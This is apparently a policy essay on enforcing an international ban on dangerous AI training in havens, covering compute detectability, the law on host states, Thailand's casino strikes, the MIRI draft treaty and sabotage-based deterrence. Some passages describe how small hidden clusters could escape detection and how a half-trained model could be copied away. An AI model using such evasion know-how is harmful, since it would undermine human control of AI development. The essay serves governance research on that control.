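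A site for 1,000 chips can use the same kind of air-cooled chiller as hospitals, hotels and supermarkets. A site for 100 chips fits inside a 12-metre shipping container, with cooling units like those on shops and offices. Electricity records are also less useful for finding smaller sites. The world has between 335 and 1,325 known data centres above 10 megawatts, few enough to inspect one by one, but millions of ordinary businesses use about as much power as 100 chips would.

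The 10-megawatt boundary is uncertain. It rests on one analysis, in which a computer program searched satellite images for data centres. The program found every one above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones, which ranged from 0.5 to 3.2 megawatts. Nobody had tried to hide any of these sites. Koopmanschap and Barten think even a cluster of between 10,000 and 100,000 chips might escape notice if it were concealed. But intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites than researchers can with public images.

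Anthropic's disclosure makes this boundary more worrying. A cluster of 10,000 H100s, at the edge of what satellites reliably detect, would take four years to repeat the Grok 4 run but less than ten months to reach 10^26 FLOP, which is more than most of the Claude models of 2026 took. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, calls the disclosure really bad news for agreements that rely on verifying computing. One reply disagrees in part, arguing that how bad the news is depends on how much computing the most dangerous capabilities require, and that Anthropic's strongest models may have taken more than 10^26 FLOP. The scarcity of researchers also weakens the pessimistic view, because 10^26 FLOP is enough only for a developer as efficient as Anthropic.

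### What happens as training gets cheaper

The gap between the two runs will shrink if training methods keep improving. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the FLOP needed to train a model of a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a 500-fold gap closes in about 5.7 years (3^5.7 ≈ 500). A thousand chips running for a month could then produce a model as capable as one that takes 5 × 10^26 FLOP today. In the table below, only the threefold rate comes from an estimate, and the other two are for comparison.

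| Yearly fall in the FLOP needed | Time to close a 100-fold gap (from 10^26 to 10^24) | Time to close a 500-fold gap (from 5 × 10^26 to 10^24) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 11.4 years | 15.3 years |
| Threefold | 4.2 years | 5.7 years |
| Tenfold | 2 years | 2.7 years |

Without a ban, such a group would still be far behind, because the computing used for frontier language models has grown about fivefold each year since 2020, according to Epoch AI. Under a ban, lawful developers would stop, and a group that kept going could eventually overtake them.

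Thresholds set in FLOP therefore go out of date. Anthropic supported 10^26 as a starting point when it backed a Californian AI law, but since June 2026 it has recommended that regulators use 10^25, according to 凤凰网. A ban could also lower its limit, but each reduction would extend it to smaller clusters, which are the hardest to find.

The MIRI draft tries to slow the fall itself by restricting research into better training methods. Scher argues that this might work because few people are capable of the research and most people avoid work that could send them to prison. He adds that many ideas that succeed in small experiments fail in large ones, so researchers need big clusters to find out which are worth using. He informally guesses that a ban would cut frontier research effort to between 1 and 10 percent of its previous level.

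If progress slowed in proportion, 10 percent of the effort would stretch those 5.7 years to 57. The actual time would probably be shorter. Researchers often duplicate one another's work, so losing nine out of ten of them would reduce progress by less than nine-tenths. Some useful research also needs very little equipment. Scher cites a finding that developers had made about half of the innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 with fewer than eight H100-equivalents, a cluster too small for any known method to detect reliably.

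AI systems that do research themselves could undo much of the benefit. McCandlish expects progress to speed up as AI does more of the work on algorithms, even if training runs do not get much bigger. A group in a haven that obtained such a system could run as many copies as its chips allowed and would no longer need to recruit many scarce researchers. Scher therefore suggests that an agreement should also prevent developers from building AI capable of this research and stop any existing systems from spreading.

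## When is a host state answerable in law, and what may other states do?

Foreign police can't enter a haven without the host state's consent to stop a group, whether it is extorting hospitals or training a prohibited model, because enforcing one country's laws on another's territory violates the second country's sovereignty. What else foreign governments may do depends largely on what the host state has done wrong. The host may be responsible because the law treats the group's conduct as the state's own, which lawyers call attribution. It may also have failed in due diligence, the duty to take reasonable steps to prevent serious harm to other states from its territory. A host that is unable to stop the group may not be at fault in either way.

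### When a group's acts count as the state's

The UN's International Law Commission set out the rules on attribution in its Articles on State Responsibility, which it completed in 2001. They are not a treaty, but international courts treat most of them as binding custom. Four articles matter most for havens:

| Article | Whose acts count as the state's | Possible example |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | State organs, such as ministries, the police and the army | A police officer who uses his position to warn a gang about a raid |
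| 5 | People or companies with legal power to do a government's work, while they are doing it | The private police of the Golden Triangle zone, if Lao law gave them police powers |
| 8 | People acting on the state's instructions, or under its direction or control | Evil Corp's attacks on NATO countries, if Russian intelligence assigned them |
| 11 | People whose acts the state acknowledges and adopts as its own | A gang whose attack the government publicly takes over as its policy |

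An official's acts count as the state's under Article 4 even if he exceeds his authority or disobeys orders, as *Scenario 14* explains. In it, CCDCOE, a NATO-accredited cyber defence centre in Estonia, analyses an imaginary ransomware campaign. A state is therefore responsible for a corrupt officer's warning to a gang, but that does not make the gang's fraud the state's act. A Cambodian senator who rents buildings to scammers is a harder case, because he belongs to the legislature but presumably acts as a private landlord. Myanmar would probably have to answer for how the Kokang families guarded the border, which it paid them to do, but not for the scam compounds they ran on the side.

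With criminal groups, the argument is usually about how much control Article 8 requires. The United States had armed, trained and paid the contras, a rebel group, to fight Nicaragua's government. In 1986 the International Court of Justice (ICJ) held that this support did not make the rebels' abuses American acts. For that, the United States would have needed "effective control" of the operations in which the abuses took place. On CCDCOE's reading, a state has effective control if it can determine when an operation begins, how the group carries it out and when it ends.

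In 1999 the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted a looser test, "overall control", in its appeal judgment against Duško Tadić, a Bosnian Serb. The state must give a group money, training, equipment or operational support and must also help to organize, coordinate or plan its operations, but it need not direct each one. The test applies only to organized groups, and in 2007 the ICJ declined to use it to decide whether a state is responsible.

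A government that leaves a gang alone meets neither test, because it has not directed the gang's attacks or helped to plan them. Chatham House says that even suggesting targets, the sixth of Healey's ten political grades, would not meet the stricter test. It also thinks LockBit's attacks are unlikely to count as Russia's. Evil Corp's alleged assignments from Russian intelligence make a stronger case for holding Russia responsible, since Article 8 covers instructions as well as control.

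Under Article 11, a state must adopt private conduct as its own, which takes more than expressing approval. Iran met this test after militants seized the American embassy in Tehran in November 1979. The ICJ found that the militants had not acted for the state at first, but became its agents once Ayatollah Khomeini approved the occupation and decided to continue it. In 2017, Vladimir Putin acknowledged that patriotic hackers might have interfered in American elections, but Chatham House considers that statement too weak to count as adoption.

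Some lawyers want a lower threshold for holding states responsible for cyberattacks. The current tests date from a time when armed groups mostly depended on states for serious weapons, whereas a ransomware affiliate can rent everything it needs from other criminals. Chatham House doubts that governments would agree on a change, since some of them benefit from the present rules. It would rather see states held responsible for harbouring the attackers.

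### The duty to take reasonable steps

The main precedent for holding a host state responsible is the Corfu Channel case. In October 1946 two British warships struck mines in Albanian waters, and more than 40 sailors died. Nobody proved who had laid the mines. The ICJ held Albania responsible anyway, because Albania had watched the channel so closely that it must have known about the mines, and it had not warned the ships. The court said that a state must not knowingly allow others to use its territory for acts contrary to the rights of other states.

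Albania's control of the territory did not prove that it knew about the mines. But the judges were willing to infer knowledge from circumstantial evidence, since Britain could not investigate freely inside Albania. A government that suspects foreign officials of protecting a haven has the same difficulty. Britain later swept the channel for mines without Albania's consent, partly to collect evidence. The court ruled that Albania's fault did not give Britain the right to do this.

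The Tehran case added the question of whether the state was able to act. Iran had already broken its duty to protect the embassy before Khomeini adopted the militants' acts, because its authorities knew of the danger, had the means to deal with it and did nothing. That duty came from treaties on diplomats, so the case only indirectly supports a general duty to control criminals.

In the Bosnian Genocide case of 2007, the ICJ found that Serbia had not committed the Srebrenica genocide, because it did not have effective control of the Bosnian Serb forces responsible. But Serbia had broken its duty to prevent genocide. It had more influence over those forces than any other state, and its leaders should have recognized the serious risk, yet they did not try to use that influence. The court said a state must use all the means reasonably available to it but need not succeed. It limited this finding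 to the Genocide Convention, although lawyers often cite the case for due diligence in general.

CCDCOE lists the conditions for a breach in the cyber context. The acts must come from or through territory or infrastructure under the state's control, infringe another state's rights and cause it serious harm, and they must be ones that would have been unlawful if the state itself had committed them. The state must also know about the acts, or be in a position where it should know, and fail to take feasible measures. An incapable government that sends the police it has, asks for help and still fails to stop the acts may therefore not be in breach.

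The law is less clear about a government that chose to be incapable, as Greece's did. Chatham House notes that lawyers have not settled whether due diligence includes preventive measures or only what the state can reasonably do once harm is under way. On the narrower view, a government could escape the duty by never building a competent police force.

Ransomware that closes hospitals and courts fits these conditions better than a romance scam. Stealing a pensioner's savings is a crime, but it may not infringe the rights of the pensioner's country. So the case against a state that shelters scam compounds probably depends more on treaties against trafficking and organized crime, which oblige their members to act whether or not a general duty exists.

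### Who accepts the duty in cyberspace

The United States, Britain, Canada, Israel and New Zealand deny that customary law imposes a general duty of due diligence in cyberspace. Most states that have published a position accept such a duty, including France, Germany, Japan, Australia and Switzerland. The European Union and the African Union also accept it in their common positions.

All of these governments can at least appeal to a voluntary norm. In 2015 a UN group of government experts agreed that states should not knowingly let others use their territory for internationally wrongful cyber acts. Strictly speaking, only states commit internationally wrongful acts, so the wording fits private criminals badly. The experts' report partly addresses this by also asking states to "seek to ensure" that non-state groups do not use their territory in this way.

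If the duty is binding, Russia has very probably broken it. CCDCOE finds no breach by its imaginary host state, whose constitution, like Russia's, bans extraditing citizens. Its reason is that the ransomware was new and complex, and the host could not have been expected to know about it. That defence would be much weaker for Russia, which knows whom the United States has publicly charged and can arrest them.

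The United States and Britain have led the pursuit of Russian ransomware gangs, but they reject the rule that would most easily make it unlawful for Russia to harbour them. One likely reason is that the same duty would apply to the two countries themselves, and hackers route many attacks through American servers.

### Responses short of force

Helping the host state is the simplest response, because with its consent foreign officers can lawfully join or even carry out a raid that would otherwise violate its sovereignty. According to *Unwilling or Unable* (Deeks, 2012), the consent has to come from someone entitled to speak for the state, preferably a head of state or similarly senior official. In Kokang that meant the government in Naypyidaw, even though the families and later the rebels controlled the territory.

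A foreign government can also use retorsion, which means unfriendly but lawful acts such as expelling diplomats, ending aid, restricting trade or imposing financial sanctions, provided no treaty forbids the measure. It can do this even if the host has broken no law. CCDCOE concludes that retorsion is the only response open to the victim in its scenario. Most measures governments have taken against Russian and Cambodian suspects need no stronger justification, since a country may generally decide who uses its banks.

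Countermeasures are acts short of force that would normally be unlawful, such as seizing another state's assets or disabling servers on its territory. An injured state may take them only after the host has breached an obligation, and only to make the host comply. It must first call on the host to stop and, unless the matter is urgent, give notice and offer to negotiate. The countermeasures must be proportionate, temporary and, as far as possible, reversible.

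A host state's failure of due diligence can itself be the breach that permits countermeasures, as France and Switzerland have said, even if nobody can attribute the attack to the host. But a government that rejects the duty of due diligence cannot easily rely on another state's breach of it. A state that mistakenly takes countermeasures against an innocent host also breaks the law itself. International courts tend to ask for "clear and convincing evidence", and one emptied compound is unlikely to meet that standard.

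It is unclear whether a country that has suffered no harm may help one that has. Estonia thinks so, and New Zealand has shown some sympathy. France disagrees, and Canada sees too little support for the idea in state practice. Some scholars would also let the injured state aim its countermeasures at the criminals directly.

Governments have barely used this part of the law in public. Chatham House finds that no state has explicitly linked its public accusations over cyberattacks to a breach of international law, and states rarely describe their responses as countermeasures. Accusing Russia of a specific breach would invite demands for evidence that intelligence agencies want to keep secret.

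A state can plead necessity even if the host is not at fault. The plea allows a state to break an obligation if that is the only way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent peril. The breach must not seriously damage another state's essential interests, and the state making the plea must not have contributed substantially to the danger. Necessity could justify disabling a server in a blameless country that is unable to act, though most lawyers think it cannot excuse armed force. The conditions are so strict that CCDCOE would reject the plea even for a ransomware campaign that delayed surgery and injured patients.

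### Force and the "unwilling or unable" doctrine

Article 51 of the UN Charter preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Under the contested "unwilling or unable" doctrine, a state attacked by a group abroad may use force against that group without the host state's consent if the host will not or cannot stop it. The doctrine covers groups acting on their own, but if the host sent the group or was substantially involved in the attack, the victim may treat the host itself as the attacker.

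Governments had used the phrase for decades without saying what it required, so Deeks, an American legal scholar, derived six factors from two centuries of practice. The attacked state should seek the host's consent or cooperation, and weigh how serious and imminent the threat is. It should ask the host to suppress the group and allow reasonable time for a reply. It should also fairly assess the host's control and capacity, and consider both what the host proposes to do and the two states' past dealings.

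The request is the factor most relevant to a complicit host, because such a host might pass it on to the group. Deeks would let the attacked state skip the request only if asking would be futile or would damage that state's security. The United States gave Pakistan no warning before the 2011 raid that killed Osama bin Laden, apparently for fear of a leak. But Deeks points out that even a hostile host may reconsider once it knows foreign forces could come.

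She took most of these factors from states' justifications for their own attacks, and accepts that this favours countries strong enough to carry out such attacks. The test is also easy to abuse. Russia used it in 2002 to justify bombing Chechen rebels in Georgia, and the United States, which uses the same test, criticized the bombing.

Chachko and Deeks (2016), in *Which States Support the 'Unwilling and Unable' Test?*, count ten states that have explicitly endorsed the test: the United States, Britain, Germany, the Netherlands, the Czech Republic, Canada, Australia, Russia, Turkey and Israel. They list Belgium, Iran and South Africa as implicit supporters, and Syria, Venezuela, Ecuador, Cuba, Brazil and Mexico as objectors. The count probably overstates support, because they classified each state by the closest it had ever come to endorsing the test, even if that state later criticized others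 for using it.

A practice becomes customary law only if states follow it because they believe the law allows or requires it. Opinio Juris' *Do Attacks on ISIS in Syria Justify the “Unwilling or Unable” Test?* (2014) quotes Deeks's admission that she had found no case where a state clearly said it was following the test out of legal obligation. Her later count includes many more official statements, most of them about Islamic State in Syria.

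*Mexico's position paper on the interpretation and application of Article 51* (2025), from the Permanent Mission of Mexico to the United Nations, argues that other governments' silence when a state invokes self-defence is not consent. States must report acts of self-defence to the Security Council, but other UN members often do not learn of these reports, and the Council does not discuss some of them. Mexico counts at least 78 invocations of Article 51 since 2021. In February 2021 it convened a meeting on the issue, where 33 delegations had three minutes each and disagreed widely. Just Security's *Self-Defense Against Non-State Actors* (2021) recounts that the United States bombed Iraqi militias in Syria a day later.

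Even supporters of the doctrine think it has limits. On 9 September 2025 Israel bombed a compound in Doha, the capital of Qatar, where Hamas leaders were discussing a ceasefire. In Just Security's *Striking Hamas in Qatar*, a scholar who has defended the doctrine for more than two decades and often sided with Israel concludes that the strike was unlawful. Qatar could have expelled the Hamas leaders, but Israel had apparently not asked it to recently, and was itself negotiating with them through Qatar.

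He also accepts that only an unwilling host commits a wrongful act. A weak government that has tried its best has breached no obligation, so other states may not take countermeasures against it. Strangely, the doctrine still lets them bomb a group on its territory. Supporters reply that the strike targets the group rather than the government, though that distinction may mean little to people who live near the target. They add that a country under attack cannot wait for its neighbour to build an army.

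For most criminal havens, the self-defence argument fails at an earlier step, because there has been no armed attack. Nearly all governments reserve that term for the gravest uses of force, though the United States applies it to any unlawful use of force. The ransomware in CCDCOE's scenario is not a use of force at all, and online fraud is even further from being one. Governments have bombed alleged criminals anyway. In January 2026 American forces struck sites in Venezuela that Washington linked to "state-backed" criminal and drug networks. The Center for International Policy's *Illegality without Consequences?* treats the operation as part of a wider erosion of legal limits on force.

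If the Security Council found a threat to peace, it could authorize force or sanctions against a haven even if no armed attack had occurred. But any permanent member can veto such a resolution. In 2022 China and Russia vetoed an American draft on North Korea that described the work of the country's hackers in detail.

### Thailand's strikes on Cambodian casinos

Thailand and Cambodia fought over their disputed border for five days in July 2025, and again from 7 December until a ceasefire on 27 December. CSIS's *From Fraud to the Frontlines* reports that Thai forces attacked at least six casino and hotel complexes with known links to online fraud in the December fighting. One was the O-Smach Resort, owned by the sanctioned senator Ly Yong Phat. Shelling there killed a security guard and wounded at least five people.

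Thailand officially justified its use of force as self-defence against the Cambodian army and did not mention scams. In a letter to the Security Council dated 9 December, the Permanent Mission of Thailand to the United Nations (2025) stated that Cambodian troops had fired on Thai soldiers on 7 December and attacked targets in five provinces the next day. It described Thailand's response as "directed solely at neutralizing the imminent danger posed by the Cambodian force". This was an ordinary claim of self-defence against another state, so Thailand did not need to show that Cambodia was unwilling or unable to control criminals.

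The Thai army said it hit casinos because Cambodian forces were using them to launch drones, house troops and store weapons. A deputy spokesman quoted in Asianet Newsable's *Thailand–Cambodia Standoff Spills Over Into Border Casinos* said the army had clear intelligence of military use for every site it attacked. Loughlin (2025), in *Beyond the Fighting*, points out that the army published no evidence for this. The claim is plausible, since the compounds are among the largest buildings near the border and their owners have reasons to do the Cambodian government favours, but nobody independent has confirmed it.

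Thailand later justified the fighting publicly as a fight against fraud. On 18 December, ten days into the renewed fighting by Loughlin's count, a Thai regional command declared that its true enemy was the transnational criminal networks. The Star's *Thailand says Cambodia border fight is also a war on scammers* (2025) reports that the army called its strikes a "war against the scam army". The announcement coincided with a visit from the Chinese official who leads Beijing's campaign against scams, and Thailand was heading for an election. Loughlin concludes that scams were part of the background to the war but did not cause it.

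Cambodia rejected both justifications. Its defence ministry called the Thai account of how the fighting began "false information" and blamed Thailand, according to Asia Media Centre's *Thai-Cambodia border conflict reignites*. The information ministry said the complexes were only hotels and casinos and held no soldiers or scammers. That is hard to believe of O-Smach, given what escaped workers had described. *When Force Replaces Law*, an opinion article from the state news agency Agence Kampuchea Presse, made the stronger legal argument that Thailand had used force without Cambodia's consent or the Security Council's authority. Thailand would have needed neither, though, if Cambodia had attacked first.

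Whether Thailand could lawfully use force therefore depends mainly on who started the shooting, which is still disputed. Even a state acting in lawful self-defence may use only the force that defence requires. A law firm's press release, ABNewswire's *SK Law Office Analysis Highlights Narrow Legal Limits on Self-Defense Claims* (2025), argues that a state may repel an attack and prevent its immediate recurrence, but may not wage a long campaign to weaken its opponent. The firm is not a leading authority, but its view is fairly conventional.

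The laws of war separately govern which targets an army may strike. A casino used to store rockets is a military target, but one used only for scams is a civilian building, however much money the scammers steal. CSIS cites an estimate that fraud cost Thais $17.2 billion in 2024, but financial loss is not an armed attack. Talk of a war on scammers therefore weakened Thailand's legal position. If the army was bombing compounds to shut down the scams, it was doing more than Thailand had claimed in its letter to the Security Council.

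The attackers also had to consider the people inside. Witnesses at O-Smach said guards would not let foreign workers leave and made them keep working while explosions shook the building. An expert quoted in NZCity's *Thailand's bombing of Cambodian casinos could be putting trafficking victims at risk* (2025) said the strikes might amount to war crimes. That would depend on what the Thai commanders knew about each building and what precautions they took, and little of this is public. Human Rights Watch's *Protect Civilians Amid Border Clashes* (2025) reports that by 22 December Cambodia's interior ministry had counted 20 civilians killed and 79 injured by Thai attacks in the renewed fighting. It also found that both armies had used explosive weapons with wide-area effects.

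### Lawful responses to each kind of host

The table applies these rules to three kinds of host. A negligent host knows about the group and could act, but neither protects it nor profits from it. States can also grant one another wider powers by treaty, as they would for AI under the MIRI draft.

| Response | Complicit host | Negligent host | Incapable host that is trying |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Help, including joint raids** | Lawful with consent, but officials may warn the group | Lawful with consent | Lawful with consent, and the most useful response |
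| **Retorsion** | Lawful | Lawful | Lawful, but it punishes a government that has broken no rule |
| **Countermeasures** | Lawful if the group's acts are attributable to the host, or if the host has breached due diligence or a treaty | Lawful only if due diligence or a treaty binds the host | Unlawful, because the host has breached nothing |
| **Necessity** | Lawful only against a grave and imminent peril, with no other way to avert it | The same | The same, since fault is irrelevant |
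| **Self-defence** | Lawful only after an armed attack, or when one is imminent on many states' view; the host itself may be a target if it sent the group or was substantially involved | The same threshold; force against the group depends on the contested "unwilling" half of the doctrine | The same threshold; force against the group depends on the contested "unable" half |

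## Which responses would be legitimate against prohibited AI training in a haven?

Existing law gives a state little basis for using force to stop a training run abroad, because training a model is not an armed attack. An AI ban could give its members wider powers. Article XII of the MIRI draft is meant to do this by allowing Protective Actions, the draft's term for sabotage, seizure or attack used to stop prohibited AI development.

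### What Article XII allows

A member may take a Protective Action if it has credible evidence that a "State or other actor" is working towards superintelligence in breach of the agreement, or is about to. A targeted state need not have joined the agreement. The action must be "necessary and proportionate" and a last resort, and it can range from a cyberattack on the training run to an air strike on the chips. The member must publish its targets and the conditions under which it will stop. It may not annex territory or try to change the regime.

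Scher and colleagues say four kinds of step should normally come first: sanctions or trade restrictions, limits on assets, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. These steps suit a government that could stop the training run but won't, whereas a visa ban does not help a government that has lost control of the district. The list is open-ended, so members could also offer a joint raid or police training, but the article doesn't mention any form of help. MIRI's later summary gives the same steps, and Scher and colleagues' 2026 conference version refers readers to the original text.

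In a post about countries outside the agreement, MIRI suggests technical assistance and cost-sharing for poorer states. The earlier draft from If Anyone Builds It allows voluntary contributions to build members' capacity. Both would make it easier for states to join and comply in ordinary times, but members would not have to provide either kind of help before using force.

Article XII also lets members skip the earlier steps in "emergencies and time-sensitive situations". This exception is large, because a four-week training run is arguably always time-sensitive. The article would apply even to a fraud syndicate's scam-writing model if its training exceeded the limit, and only the requirement that a response be "proportionate" would rule out an air strike on the syndicate's building.

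The precedents that Scher and colleagues cite targeted governments' own programmes rather than private groups whose host states were too weak to stop them. They include the reported use of the Stuxnet cyberweapon by the United States and Israel against Iranian centrifuges, the 1998 bombing of Iraq and the June 2025 strikes on Iran's nuclear sites.

### When the government cannot open the gate

A government that has lost control of a district may be unable to meet the draft's 24-hour deadline for admitting inspectors. In Karen State, one day would be too little time to bargain with the militia or assemble a force that could get past its guards.

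Chemical weapons inspectors faced this problem in Syria in October 2013. The government had agreed to the visits, and inspectors reached 21 of the 23 sites it had declared, but fighting kept them out of the other two. They later checked one of these using sealed cameras that Syrian staff carried in. This was possible because the government could still get its own people to the site.

The draft does not distinguish a government that refuses to admit an inspection team from one that agrees but fails to get the team in. If the Executive Council finds a violation, Article XI lets it demand more monitoring, make the country give up AI hardware, call for sanctions or recommend Protective Actions. A better rule would require separate records of whether the government consented and whether the team got in. If the government consented but the team still could not enter, the next step would be an armed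 escort or a joint operation.

A patron could also block an inspection. The Executive Council approves inspections by consensus, so the United States or China could protect a friendly host by withholding its agreement. The earlier draft required only a majority of a fifteen-member council.

### Can the agreement bind countries outside it?

Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty creates no obligations for a state that has not consented to it. In Article XII, coalition members promise one another not to treat a Protective Action as aggression, but a country that never joined would keep all its rights under the UN Charter if a member bombed a warehouse on its territory.

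Scher and colleagues also invoke the right of self-defence, arguing that superintelligence anywhere would threaten every member. But a group of states cannot expand that right against an outsider just by declaring a threat, so the argument would have to hold under the ordinary law of self-defence.

Countries that do join have arguably consented in advance. The African Union's founding treaty is a partial precedent, since its members accept that the Union may intervene in a member state over war crimes, genocide or crimes against humanity. But the Union's assembly has to decide on an intervention first, whereas Article XII lets a single state act on its own judgement and have the action reviewed afterwards.

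Under the draft, a country that withdraws would still be subject to Protective Actions. Scher and colleagues compare this to the UN sanctions on North Korea after its 2006 nuclear test, when it had already left the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Those sanctions bound North Korea because the Security Council imposed them and North Korea was still a UN member. Without the Council's approval, a coalition can still refuse to sell chips to outsiders or let them use its banks, but it cannot give itself a right to attack those countries.

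### Fault, risk and supply

On the fault view, other states may coerce a host only if the host is to blame. Sanctions on an incapable state fall on people who did not train the model and could not have stopped it. The practical argument may be stronger. A weak but honest government may be the first to hear of a hidden site, and it will tell others only if it expects help rather than sanctions or bombs. Requiring proof of fault also makes it harder for a powerful state to invent an excuse for an attack.

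This view is less restrictive than it sounds, because a blameless host can invite foreign police in. Its main weakness is that establishing blame takes time. Investigators spent years working out who protected Cambodia's scam compounds, and some of the answers are still disputed.

On the risk view, the danger justifies intervention, regardless of fault. Port authorities may quarantine a ship that carries plague even though the crew did nothing wrong. Similarly, if a training run could kill everyone, others may stop it, which would also protect the host's own citizens. MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) compares the proposed agreement to a wartime alliance and argues that some developers want the power of superintelligence too much for any threat to deter them, so the coalition has to make the work impossible.

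This view has trouble with very small probabilities. Suppose, for illustration, that a run has a one-in-a-million chance of killing all eight billion people. The expected toll is 8,000 deaths, more than most air strikes cause, so a strike to stop the run looks justified. But nobody can tell a one-in-a-million danger from a one-in-a-billion one, and a reckless government could pick whichever number it liked. The calculation should also include the chance that the strike starts a war. The risk view is therefore most convincing when there are solid grounds to think a particular run is dangerous, and when the action harms the machines rather than the people around them. A run just above 10^24 FLOP, using methods published in 2025, would not be a strong case.

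On the supply view, governments should focus more on chips than on hosts. MIRI writes that many of the problems outsiders could cause are "moot if they simply don't have the chips". The coalition would refuse to sell chips or chipmaking machines to non-members, and would check that nobody abroad was renting the coalition's computers for prohibited work. Existing chips wear out, so a haven's stock would shrink. The coalition would also pay former AI developers to do safer research, which would make them more expensive to hire elsewhere. None of these measures requires judging a foreign government's motives or bombing anyone.

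But cutting off the supply of chips works slowly. Chips last for years, and there are already enough with no known owner for many prohibited runs. MIRI also accepts that researchers outside the coalition could reduce the number of chips a dangerous run needs, though it expects this to take a state with few chips many years. Denying chips makes the host's attitude matter less in the long run, but it would not stop anyone from using a thousand chips already in a warehouse.

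### The threat of sabotage

In 2025, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed another approach, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). They expect great powers to sabotage any rival that comes close to superintelligence, because the rival could use it to dominate them or could lose control of it, which could destroy them. A power that expects to be sabotaged may hold back. The sabotage could be a hidden cyberattack that spoils a training run or, at the extreme, physical destruction of a data centre.

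The critics mostly have a contest between the United States and China in mind. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, argues that neither country could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other without using nuclear weapons. He adds that intelligence would be too poor to justify starting a war, that there is no clear threshold for when to attack, and that each side would constantly fear a surprise strike. He wants the two powers to promise not to attack each other's AI projects and to make their societies more resilient. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* also argues that a rival's progress is harder to see than the deterrence proposal assumes.

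Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that these dangers come from the race itself and would exist without their proposal. They regard a bid for total dominance as an act of aggression, and sabotaging it as self-defence. They think red lines need not be exact because states can clarify them through talks and small early attacks. One development they say would clearly justify disruption is a large fleet of AI systems designing its successors without human help.

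Delaney, in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, breaks the prediction into three steps. He gives a 70 percent chance that China would expect an American superintelligence to disempower it. If so, he gives a 60 percent chance that Chinese attacks would delay the American work by at least six months and, if they did, a 60 percent chance that the United States would back down. The combined probability is about 25 percent.

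The threat of an attack would be much more credible against a haven, because a coalition would face one building instead of hundreds, and usually a host without nuclear weapons. But the building would be harder to find. Hendrycks and Khoja rely on frontier data centres being too large and hot to hide, which isn't true of a site with a thousand chips.

Deterrence also requires someone who hears the threat and can respond to it. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that deterrence works only if the important players already believe in the system, and warns that there is always somebody who hasn't got the message. That person might be a militia commander. Threatening an incapable host is useless even if it hears the threat, because it cannot comply. The threat might still deter the investor whose $30 million worth of chips would be destroyed.

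Sabotage between great powers could even help havens. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) notes that a system of mutual sabotage largely requires security tight enough to keep models from non-state groups but loose enough for rival states to watch and sabotage each other. Delaney's list of policies for people who favour the system includes not pursuing the highest level of cybersecurity. Gaps left open for a rival's spies might also let thieves steal a finished model, and a group in a haven would then not need to train one.

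### One facility, three hosts

Suppose a group has put 1,000 smuggled H100s in a warehouse near a border and started a run that will take 29 days. On the tenth day, an engineer defects and gives a foreign government the address, which leaves 19 days. The host country has joined the agreement. The table gives one reasonable order of steps for three different hosts.

| | National leaders protect the site | Local officials protect it, against the leaders' wishes | A militia holds the area |
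|---|---|---|---|
| **Whom to approach** | The head of government, without naming the source or the exact building | The head of government, with the address, but not the provincial police | The government for consent, and the militia through anyone who has influence over it |
| **Pressure** | Sanctions on the officials and backers; cuts to fuel and power | A freeze on the local protectors' money | Cuts to fuel and power; a reward for handing over the chips |
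| **Entry** | A demand for immediate inspection | A raid by national police from another region, with foreign technicians | A joint raid, or a foreign one with the government's consent |
| **Last resort** | Sabotage, then a strike on the machines | Sabotage, with the leaders' consent if possible | A strike on the machines, with the government's consent if possible |

If national leaders protect the site, any broad sanctions would harm ordinary citizens, and neighbours would risk retaliation. If other states mistook this host for one that was unable to close the site and offered to help, its officials would probably accept, learn the address and warn the group, which could drive off with the chips and a saved copy of the half-trained model.

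In the second case, confronting the governor would mainly hurt the national leaders, who may need the governor's votes or soldiers. Foreign money and political backing could make this easier for them. If outsiders assumed the whole state was complicit, their sanctions would hurt the people most likely to order the raid. If they thought the province merely lacked competent police, they might send vehicles and radios to the officers guarding the warehouse.

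Where a militia holds the land, a raid endangers local residents, while the coalition only pays for it. Buying the chips from the militia might be quicker and more humane than a raid, but it would reward the militia for hosting the training. Treating the country's government as complicit would be a serious mistake, because sanctions would not reach the militia and might provoke the government into refusing consent for a raid. The coalition would then have to either conduct the raid unlawfully or let the developer finish the model.

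The foreign government may not know which of the three kinds of host it faces, so it should begin with steps that suit them all. It can watch the roads, stop fuel and spare parts at the border, freeze the developer's own accounts and move a raiding team nearby. It can also ask the host's leaders to let that team in, with or without local police. An incapable government loses less by agreeing than a protective one, though a refusal would not prove complicity.

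### Weeks against months

Past enforcement against criminal havens would mostly have been too slow to stop a 29-day training run. China took almost nine months to get the Kokang families into custody after its foreign minister raised the matter. Chen Zhi was in Chinese custody twelve weeks after the United States indicted him, and Ly Yong Phat's compounds were still running eight months after the United States sanctioned him. Enforcement was faster when a government with its own forces in the area had decided to act. Myanmar's army handed over three members of the Ming family within four days of the Chinese warrants, and Laos gave illegal businesses 16 days to leave the Golden Triangle.

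New sanctions would therefore be unlikely to stop a run that had already begun. The draft's procedure is quick by diplomatic standards but would still take up much of the 19 days. A suspected state has five days to explain itself. If the Council then agrees to an inspection, the state has another 24 hours to grant access. Scher and colleagues hope this is fast enough for members to wait for a ruling before they use force.

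Outsiders would have more time to respond if they found the site while the group was still buying the chips, smuggling them in and installing them. Under the draft, an undeclared cluster of that size is illegal even before training starts. A smaller cluster of 100 chips would take more than nine months to finish the same run, long enough for pressure on the host to have some effect. An air strike achieves much less once the run is over, because someone may already have copied the model to a hard drive and taken it away.

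### Does the host's fault decide whether others may act?

We can test this by keeping the danger the same and changing only the host. If the leaders protect the site, other states may punish them as well as stop the run. If a militia holds the site and the government wants it gone, punishing the government is wrong on the fault view and pointless on the risk view. But the machines are just as dangerous, and the government would presumably welcome their removal. Other states may act in both cases, and the distinction determines only how they act, in what order and against whom.

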